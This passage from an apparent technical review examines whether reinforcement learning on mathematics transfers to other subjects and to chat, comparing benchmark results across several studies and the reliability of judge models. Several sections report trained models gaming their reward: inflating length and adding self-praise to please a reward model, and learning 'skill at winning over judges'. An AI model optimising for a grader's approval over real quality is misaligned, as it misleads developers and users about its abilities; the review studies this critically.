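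A model that learns little mathematics can still score high on the index, because the index divides by the mathematics gain. The copy that imitated shorter solutions gained only 3 points on AIME 2024 and lost 6 on programming. Yet its index for other reasoning is 741.5, more than nine times that of the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

The low ACPBench starting score is doubtful. Huan and colleagues measured 10.7% for the untuned model, but Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same model. After mathematics training, the two teams' scores were almost identical, at 66.1% and 65.4%. So about 44 of the 55 points that Huan and colleagues measured seem to come from how they prompted or marked the untuned model, which is a kind of format gain. With 54.3% as the starting score, their index for the group would drop from 84 to about 14. The programming gain is better supported. Cheng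 and colleagues trained the same model on nearly the same problems, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 29.4% to 35.3%.

### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues compared 18 publicly released models with the model each was trained from. Their 16 benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" subjects, which include medicine (PubMedQA and MedQA), law (LegalBench) and finance (FinBench). A benchmark counts as in-domain if its subject matches the model's training data, even if none of its questions appeared in that data.

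On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points in-domain and lost 3.19 points out-of-domain, but both averages depend on a few models. Two versions of Absolute Zero, a model trained on coding tasks, gained 30 and 25 points in-domain, while the other 16 models lost slightly on average even in the subjects they had trained on. Out-of-domain, three models lost between 23 and 28 points, and the other 15 gained slightly on average. The median model still lost about 2.5 points out-of-domain, and only six of the 18 gained there.

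Released models differ in many ways besides their training subject, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained by SFT to imitate R1's reasoning. They used GRPO to train one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-intensive subjects, with 40,000 questions for each.

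The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 elsewhere, because its losses in knowledge-intensive subjects outweighed its gain in programming. The copy trained on programming also got worse in knowledge-intensive subjects. The third copy, trained on knowledge-intensive questions, improved at mathematics but got worse on the benchmarks closest to its own training.

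When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Both models gained about 5 points more in mathematics than elsewhere, and they conclude that weak transfer is inherent in this kind of training. That conclusion is too strong, because Llama got better at other subjects while the other model got worse. This difference matters more to a user than how much more each model gained in mathematics than elsewhere.

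### Why code is easier to reach than law

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming proceed in definite logical steps, while a legal or financial question may require the model to interpret a long document and weigh conflicting evidence. To test this, they had one model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and another label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, execution or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between subjects, with zero meaning no difference. Mathematics and programming differed by 0.18, mathematics and the knowledge-intensive group by 0.29, and programming and the knowledge-intensive group by 0.69.

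These figures fit the good transfer between mathematics and code. They can't explain why knowledge-intensive training improved mathematics while mathematics training did not help in return, because the measure is the same in both directions. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that many medical and legal questions depend on facts, which practising mathematics does not supply.

The tests of law and medicine are also weaker than those of mathematics. Hu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 3.3% on PubMedQA and 6.4% on LegalBench before another team trained it on finance. PubMedQA questions have only three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "maybe", so guessing would score far higher than 3.3%. The program that extracts the model's answers evidently missed most of them, so the further drop to 1.3% after the finance training is weak evidence about medical ability.

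In Cheng and colleagues' study, mathematics training changed both models' scores on the medical benchmark HEAD-QA by less than one point. The study scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each option, without letting it reason first. This method is unlikely to detect better reasoning, so the result doesn't show that mathematics training is useless in medicine.

The length of training also matters. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics run, the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened during training, then levelled off after one pass through the data. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their runs to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. A team that stops training when its mathematics score is highest may therefore stop at a poor point for other subjects.

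### The same mathematics, two models

Cheng and colleagues directly tested the influence of the base model. They trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on the problems that Huan and colleagues had used. Unlike the Qwen model, Gemma had already gone through instruction tuning. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen before (%) | Qwen after (%) | Gemma before (%) | Gemma after (%) |
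|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling outside software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Some of those changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences on ToolUse, MC-TACO and ACPBench are large. Gemma also learned much less mathematics, so it had less to transfer. During its earlier tuning, it had probably learned some of what reinforcement learning teaches a raw pretrained model, such as how to answer a question and stop.

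This partly reconciles Huan and colleagues' results with those of Hu and colleagues. Huan and colleagues trained a raw model, which had room to improve at almost everything. Hu and colleagues trained models that could already answer questions, and saw small gains and small losses. Some of a raw model's broad improvement may therefore be ordinary question-answering skill that any further tuning would have taught it. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on chat requests improved a raw model's programming about as much as training on mathematics did.

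Results can differ even when the base model is the same. Two teams trained the same Qwen model on nearly the same data, but Huan and colleagues' version gained 0.8 points on IFEval, while Cheng and colleagues' lost 6.6. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps instead of 140, which might explain the loss, but their model also scored much lower on AIME 2024 (33.1% against 55.7%). Since similar runs can differ this much, a change of a few points on one test is weak evidence about whether gains carry over.

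Cheng and colleagues looked at individual answers to see what had gone wrong. One ToolUse task asked for five facts about axolotls. The untuned Qwen model made one correct tool call. After the mathematics training, it made the same call, but then invented a continuation of the conversation and repeated the call, so it failed the task. One HaluEval item contained the false claim that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, along with background text dating *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846. The untuned model rejected the claim and the tuned one accepted it. The first error could come from a habit of writing longer answers, but the second looks like a real loss of accuracy.

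### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model of how training on one subject can both help and harm another. In it, a language model answers question x in two stages. It first picks a strategy z from a fixed list, such as deriving a formula or trying every case, and then uses that strategy to produce an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

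Reinforcement learning raises the probability of strategies that work on the training questions. The change spreads to a new question x′ according to how much its internal representation φ(x′) overlaps with that of each training question xᵢ:

c(x′, xᵢ) = ⟨φ(x′), φ(xᵢ)⟩ ÷ ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is zero for unrelated representations. Each strategy gets a support score for the new question, equal to the sum of the overlaps with all the training questions on which it works. Let S be the set of strategies with the highest support score, M the set of strategies that actually work on the new question, and P₀ the probabilities before training. The transfer theorem then gives the chance of picking a working strategy after training:

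P(working strategy | x′) = P₀(S ∩ M | x′) ÷ P₀(S | x′)

Training removes every strategy outside S and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Whether this helps on the new question depends on how many of the remaining strategies work on it.

Suppose a model has three strategies, and on either of two new tasks it would derive a formula 20% of the time, try every case 30% of the time and answer at once 50% of the time. The training set has two mathematics questions, each with an overlap of 0.5 with both tasks. Deriving a formula and trying every case each work on both questions, while answering at once works on neither. The support scores are therefore 1, 1 and 0, so S contains the first two strategies. After training, the model derives a formula 40% of the time, tries every case 60% of the time and never answers at once.

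If the first task is a physics problem that only a derivation can solve, training doubles the chance that the model picks the right strategy, from 20% to 40%. If the second task is a tool call that requires an immediate answer, the same training reduces that chance from 50% to zero, because the model now uses other strategies instead.

For SFT, the support score counts only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher solved both training questions by derivation, only derivation would remain. The physics problem would benefit even more, but the model could no longer solve a task that required trying cases. This fits the heavier forgetting after SFT and the finding that SFT on a Qwen model's solutions harmed Gemma more than Qwen, probably because the Qwen student shared more of the teacher's strategies.

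The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the list of strategies and the internal representations stay fixed, that the training questions have unrelated representations, and that the model can learn to answer all of them correctly. Training must also continue to its limit, with a penalty for drifting from the original model that shrinks towards zero. To derive accuracy from strategy choice, Cheng and colleagues also assume that training does not affect how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task. Real training stops much earlier and changes the representations, so scores fall by a few points instead of falling to zero as the theorem would predict.

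Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps or list the working strategies for their benchmarks, so developers can use their model to explain a gain or loss afterwards but not yet to predict which will occur.

To check whether strategies shift, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before training and 16 after, then had a language model group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the original model's 16 answers to that question. Those methods are not necessarily new, because a method that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

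### New abilities or old ones?

Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their trained versions when given many attempts, which started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones appear more often. Cheng and colleagues extended the comparison to 1,024 attempts per question. Their results for the Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics follow.

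| Test | Pass@1 before (%) | Pass@1 after (%) | Pass@1024 before (%) | Pass@1024 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The trained model always does better than the original with one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, it does worse on three tests and better on three. Gemma's pass@1024 fell on both AIME exams but rose from 16% to 30% on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task on which both models initially did very poorly.

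The AIME results are too close to support a conclusion. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen model failed to solve two questions that the untuned model had solved in 1,024 attempts, one three times and the other once. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two questions that the untuned model had not, one of them only once. The GPQA result is even less informative because its questions have four options, so 1,024 attempts will almost always include the right one by luck.

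Pass@1024 depends heavily on questions that a language model almost never solves. If training raises the success rate on a question from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, pass@1 barely changes but pass@1024 rises from 19% to 87%. A large gain can therefore come from using a rare strategy more often. In Cheng and colleagues' model, pass@1024 can rise or fall without the language model learning any new strategy. But they assume a fixed list of strategies, so their model can't show that real training never adds one.

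Two programming problems provide stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of the Qwen model on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems. On one CodeContests problem, the untuned model had succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first. The trained copy failed every time because its programs were too slow, which is a clear loss of something the model could do before. On another problem, the trained copy succeeded 74 times and the untuned model never did. That is a large gain, but the untuned model could have had a success rate of up to about 0.3% that the test missed.

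Cheng and colleagues cite other studies that suggest further reasons for disagreement. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that marking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model leads, as it did on Alam and Rastogi's timetable puzzle.

The pattern Yue and colleagues found is common in mathematics, but it has exceptions. No finite number of attempts can distinguish a new ability from one that was previously extremely rare.

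### Training on several subjects

Developers can train on more subjects if gains don't carry over reliably, but the evidence that this works is mixed. When Hu and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive questions, it gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on the knowledge-intensive questions. Cheng and colleagues had better results when they added 5,000 coding problems to mathematics training. Compared with training on mathematics alone, this raised the Qwen model's CodeContests score from 23.6% to 30.2% and its AIME 2024 score from 33.1% to 46.2%, but its IFEval score fell further, from 59.6% to 56.7%.

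Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more consistent benefit in *Transferability for General Reasoning*. They trained two small models on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, science, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code will do). They used up to 1,000 questions per subject. They tested the models on 14 held-out benchmarks and gave each subject equal weight in the average.

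| Model | Before (%) | All subjects equally often (%) | Adaptive choice of subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.8 | 31.8 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.2 | 29.2 | 31.3 |

On every subject tested, training on an equal mix of all six subjects beat training on any one of them. Part of that advantage may come from the mixture having six times as many questions to draw on. Some of the gain also probably comes from learning the answer format, especially for the raw Qwen model, whose score on HiTab, a benchmark of questions about tables, rose from 13.7% to 54.5%. All 14 benchmarks belong to subjects in the training mixture, which included neither law nor medicine. The results therefore show that a model can improve at six subjects at once, but not whether those gains carry over to other subjects.

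Yang and colleagues also trained on one subject at a time, and mathematics was one of the least useful for improving the others. Training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for mathematics. They suggest that the pretraining of models such as Qwen3 already includes so much mathematics and code that further training on them improves existing skills without helping in other subjects.

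Their adaptive method uses this unevenness to choose what to practise next. It favours subjects on which the model gets a mixture of right and wrong answers, because GRPO learns most there. It also favours subjects whose updates point in the same direction as those of other subjects. If g is the gradient from the chosen subject, gⱼ is the gradient from subject j and η is the step size, one update changes the training loss on subject j by approximately

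−η⟨g, gⱼ⟩

A positive inner product means practising the chosen subject should also reduce the loss on subject j. Yang and colleagues estimate these products from gradients that training already computes, which adds less than 1% to the running time. Choosing subjects only by how much the model could learn from them gave 32.1% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, so most of the improvement came from taking transfer into account. The adaptive method gave mathematics and programming less than an equal share of training, but the Qwen model still scored slightly higher than it did with equal shares, with 60.1% rather than 59.6% on MATH-500 and 66.7% rather than 65.2% on HumanEval.

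## Do gains carry over to open-ended chat and arena-style tests?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can greatly raise a raw pretrained model's scores on open-ended chat, but it seems to do little for a model that has already learned to answer requests. Training on chat requests with a reward model helps both kinds of model. Almost all the evidence comes from judge models.

### How a judge produces a score

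Arena-Hard started from 200,000 questions that people had put to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted the questions by topic, had a model rate them on qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 demanding ones. For each question, a judge model writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's response with one from a fixed baseline, an older GPT-4. It gives one of five verdicts, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever response comes first.

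A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one win and a tie as half a win. Suppose the judge strongly prefers the tested model's response when the two are shown in one order, and slightly prefers the baseline's when the order is reversed. The model then has three wins and one loss on that question, a win rate of 75%. An overall score of 50% means the model is level with the baseline, not that half its answers are right.

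AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests and uses responses from GPT-4 Turbo as its baseline. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), the AlpacaEval 2 judge names the better response in a single token, and the score uses the probability of each choice. WildBench has 1,024 requests from real users and gives the judge a checklist for each one. In its pairwise form, a response scores between −100 (much worse than GPT-4's) and 100 (much better).

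Scores are comparable only within one version of a benchmark. Arena-Hard v2 replaced the old GPT-4 baseline with stronger models and added 250 creative-writing requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 30.8% on the first version and 5.6% on the second in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

Judges often score long responses higher, so AlpacaEval 2 fits a statistical model that predicts the verdicts partly from the difference in length, then estimates what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long. Arena-Hard's optional "style control" makes the same kind of adjustment for length and formatting, such as headings and lists. Neither method corrects for other biases, such as one towards a confident tone.

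A judge's preference therefore measures something different from correctness. A judge may prefer a longer solution with a mistake it missed over a correct two-line solution that a checker would give full marks. Li and colleagues found that Arena-Hard ranked 20 models much as human voters had, with a rank correlation of 93%. But those models came from many developers and differed widely in quality, so the result is weaker evidence that a judge can compare two versions of one model, particularly if one version has learned in training what judges like.

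### Separating the prompts from the reward

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both their prompts and their reward, so comparing them can't show whether the prompts or the reward caused a difference in results. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately in a set of runs that includes their mathematics training of Qwen3-4B-Base. Every run used the same PPO algorithm and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests.

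| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
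| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The two runs on mathematics used the same problems in the same order, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward. Replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. When the training questions came from many subjects, the same change added 12.7 and 7.8 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters more when good responses can differ in more than the final answer, which competition problems rarely allow.

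The four runs with the reward model differ only in their prompts. As the prompts became more open-ended, scores rose from 34.3% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 65.8% to 79.4% on Arena-Hard. Chat training scored 31 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than ordinary mathematics training. About 4 of those points came from changing the reward, and 27 from then changing the prompts. The split can't be checked by changing the prompts first, because chat requests have no reference answers for a checker to use.

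Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained from the same base model on 230,000 questions with a checker, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as Yin and colleagues' model after training on 5,000 mathematics problems. The checker alone more than doubled the base model's Arena-Hard score, so Yin and colleagues go too far in concluding that gains in open-ended conversation "require a reward model". Their results suggest, though, that training with a checker levels off well below what a reward model can reach on chat requests.

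Training on chat also improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The chat-trained model scored 79.2% on MATH-500 against 79.8%, a difference of three questions, although only 4.4% of its training prompts concerned mathematics. The gap was slightly larger on AIME, at 11.7% against 14.3%. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH-500 score to 76.4%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may reward sound reasoning, but almost any sensible reinforcement learning might also get this base model to use mathematics it had already learned.

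The size of the chat gain is less certain than the table suggests. After 10 passes through the chat prompts, the model won 58.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, or 45.1% after adjusting for length. After 15 passes, it won 68.8%, or 61.2% adjusted, so the adjustment shrank from 13 points to 8 although the training was otherwise the same. Two smaller reward models produced adjusted scores of about 54%. Those scores are still far above any score achieved with the checker, as is the 63.6% that a larger base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, reached after chat training. The same base model reached 35.6% after mathematics training.

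The order of training matters too. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics with a checker, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its Arena-Hard score stayed at about 80%.

### Learning to answer at all

After mathematics training, the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 26.5% to 64.2%, a surprisingly large gain for a model that practised no conversation. The gain was so large partly because the base model was bad at answering requests of any kind. It hit the 4,096-token length limit on 25.6% of the Arena-Hard questions, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training.

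Unfinished answers don't explain most of the jump, though. Even if the base model lost every comparison where it hit the limit, it won only about 36% of the others (26.5 ÷ 0.744). Finishing every answer would therefore have added about 9 of the nearly 38 points gained. The rest could come from better content or from other basic habits, such as addressing the request and avoiding repetition.

The timing suggests that the chat gains came from changes in the model's habits. After one pass through the mathematics problems, its MATH-500 score had risen by 4 points, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was 3.0%, slightly below where it started, and its HumanEval programming score had fallen from 58.5% to 7.3%. Yin and colleagues attribute such early scores mostly to how quickly a model learns the response format. By the fifth pass, the AlpacaEval 2 score had reached 27.2%, and ten more passes added less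 than 3 points. A general improvement in reasoning would more likely have raised the chat and mathematics scores together.

A better test is to start from a model that can already hold a conversation. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
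| Mathematics with a checker | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 47.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat with a reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Training Llama on mathematics with a checker added 1.2 points on Arena-Hard, compared with 37.7 for the raw Qwen model, whereas chat training still added 20 points to Llama's score. Most of Qwen's gain therefore probably came from learning to answer at all. The comparison is imperfect because Llama is a different model and also learned less mathematics, so it had less to carry over.

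### Reasoning models that lag at chat

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, reached a much more negative conclusion about mathematics training. They tested released reasoning models on chat benchmarks and found that they scored lower than ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench. Their results for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models include the following.

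| Model | How it learned | WildBench (−100 to 100) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pretraining only | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT on R1's responses | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT on worked reasoning | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General instruction tuning | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 |

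Only SimpleRL-Zoo in this table tests reinforcement learning on its own. It started from the raw Qwen2.5-7B and scores 31 points higher than that model on AlpacaEval 2, a larger gain than Yin and colleagues measured. It still trails Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all three benchmarks. The two papers differ mostly in what they compare a mathematics-trained model with, since Yin and colleagues use the raw model it came from and Bhaskar and colleagues use a model with ordinary instruction tuning. The lag also depends on the benchmark, as OpenThinker2-7B trails the instruction-tuned model on WildBench but beats it on the other two.

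Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they used SFT to teach a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer requests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Its MATH-500 score rose from 13.0% to 21.5%, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 26.8% to 25.3%, and its WildBench score rose by only 3 points. These results agree well with Yin and colleagues' result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

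The models' different starting points therefore probably explain why the two papers' results differ. In both papers, the models that improved greatly at chat after training on mathematics were base Qwen models, while those that improved little in the controlled tests were Llama models that could already chat. Neither paper trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model on mathematics alone and tested it on chat, so some of the difference could come from the model family.

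### Rewarding the response after the reasoning

Bhaskar and colleagues' own method combines reasoning, as in RLVR, with the reward used in RLHF. The model writes a plan and then a response, and a reward model scores only the response. They trained on about 7,500 real user requests, and for each model they trained a matching one that responded without reasoning first. The table shows averages across the three chat benchmarks.

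| Starting model | After SFT, no reasoning | After SFT, with reasoning | After chat RL, no reasoning | After chat RL, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Bhaskar and colleagues put the benefit of reasoning at 3 to 7 points, but in this table it ranges from 3.3 to 8.2. Chat training added 15 to 25 points, with or without reasoning. For the two models that started from raw pretraining, reasoning already gave an advantage after SFT, and chat training slightly reduced it. The advantage grew during reinforcement learning only for the two instruction-tuned models. The averages give extra weight to WildBench, whose scale is twice as wide as the others.

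Training on a mixture of chat and mathematics prompts gave most of the benefits of each. The Llama model without reasoning scored 21.4% on MATH-500, as good as with mathematics training alone. It also kept about 90% of the gain from chat training on WildBench and half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2.

The models probably learned, in part, to write what the reward model scores highly. Responses grew by about 170 words during chat training. The share containing self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response", rose by 11 percentage points in the Llama model without reasoning and by 22 points in the one with it. Chat training also hurt the models' ability to follow exact instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.6% on IFEval, but 57.1% after SFT and chat training with reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which cannot reliably detect whether a response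 has obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas".

### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check whether a response follows an exact instruction, so generalisation in chat can be tested without a judge. IFEval builds its questions from 25 types of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new types for a benchmark, IFBench. One requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. They also wrote 29 separate types for training, and attached the IFBench constraints to previously unreleased user requests.

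They then used GRPO to train models on their 29 constraint types and IFEval's 25. IFEval therefore tests familiar constraints on new requests, while IFBench tests unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues later ran plain GRPO on a filtered subset of 3,798 training prompts.

| Model | IFEval before (%) | IFEval after (%) | IFBench before (%) | IFBench after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its own RLVR | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
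| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (Huang and colleagues) | 81.5 | 84.5 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (Huang and colleagues) | 83.6 | 84.8 | 27.0 | 35.7 |

All five models improved by between 9 and 28 points on constraints they had not practised. They could already answer requests before this training, so the gains do not come only from learning to respond. However, the new constraints were not entirely unfamiliar, because Pyatkin and colleagues designed the types of training constraint to exercise skills that IFBench also tests, such as counting, copying and formatting.

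Pyatkin and colleagues argue that most models overfit to IFEval, because leading models score above 80% there and below 50% on IFBench. The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, since they deliberately made IFBench hard. More convincing is a smaller experiment in which they trained a model on the types of constraint IFEval uses, but with different numbers. For example, the maximum number of sentences was set between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse on IFEval than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

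The gains came with worse performance in ordinary chat. Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. In one case, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and requested certain keywords in the response. The trained model kept repeating the keywords and never answered the question. A GPT-4.1 judge that saw the requests without their constraints also judged the untrained model's responses to be better.

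Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by combining the checker with a reward model. A response that met a constraint earned a bonus if the reward model also rated it well, and lost half a point if not. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score dropped to 30%, erasing most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. Tülu's scores from a judge fell after it was trained to follow exact instructions, and Bhaskar and colleagues' models got worse at following such instructions when trained for a judge's approval, so a developer who measures only one of these abilities could easily miss a decline in the other.

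### How much depends on the judge

Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as their judge. When they had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again, their ranking stayed the same but their scores fell sharply.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini judge (%) | Arena-Hard, Qwen judge (%) | Arena-Hard, Gemini judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a checker | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
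| Many subjects with a checker | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

On Arena-Hard, the mathematics-trained model beats the old GPT-4 according to the Qwen judge but clearly loses to it according to Gemini. The chat-trained model scores higher than the mathematics-trained one with both judges, though its lead is about half as large with Gemini. Style control barely changes the lead. With it, the Qwen judge gives the chat-trained model 77.0% and the mathematics-trained model 62.8%. Yin and colleagues did not have Gemini judge the base model, so only the Qwen judge's scores show how much mathematics training improved on it, from 26.5% to 64.2%.

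Whether a score rises or falls can even depend on the judge. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward for well-organised reasoning that needs no reference answers. The paper compares this method with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and EMPO, which rewards a model for being less uncertain. All the models started from Qwen3-4B, and three judges scored the same WildBench responses. The table shows the change from the base model in points.

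| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.43 | −0.21 | −7.98 |
| EMPO | −0.71 | −0.05 | −7.07 |
| SARL with GRPO | +9.10 | +5.34 | +1.82 |
| SARL with PPO | +10.35 | +4.93 | +4.36 |

DPO looks harmless or slightly helpful when GPT-4o is the only judge, but clearly harmful when Claude Sonnet 5 is. Wang and colleagues warn that the judges use the scale differently, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared directly, and each row comes from a single training run. Both versions of SARL improved under every judge, which is better evidence than a larger gain under one judge.

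A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same responses. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare the same two sets of responses to 500 Arena-Hard v2 prompts. Between identical runs, the outcome changed on 21% of the prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38% of the outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.18 points. Asking for only a verdict, with no reasoning, and making other cuts to the instructions lowered the score by 4 points.

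An average over hundreds of prompts can therefore support a claim about a 15-point difference, such as the one between chat and mathematics training on Arena-Hard, but it is weak evidence for a difference as small as the 1.2 points that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained from mathematics training. In Yorke's three identical runs, the tested model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

Training a model against a judge makes that judge's scores even harder to interpret. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard v2's creative-writing requests and 86.2% on its hard ones. When trained with a judge that graded responses one at a time, the same model scored 89.6% on creative writing but 39.1% on the hard requests. We can't tell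 from the scores alone how much of the model's performance comes from better writing and how much from skill at winning over judges.

Human readers can check the automated judges' verdicts, but the studies here make little use of them. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a blind comparison on 50 WildBench prompts. People preferred the chat-trained Llama with reasoning to the one without it 62% of the time, in line with the judge. They also preferred Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the smaller chat-trained model without reasoning 60% of the time, although WildBench's judge had put the smaller model 17 points ahead. On 50 prompts, 60% is a split of 30 to 20, which could easily be due to chance.

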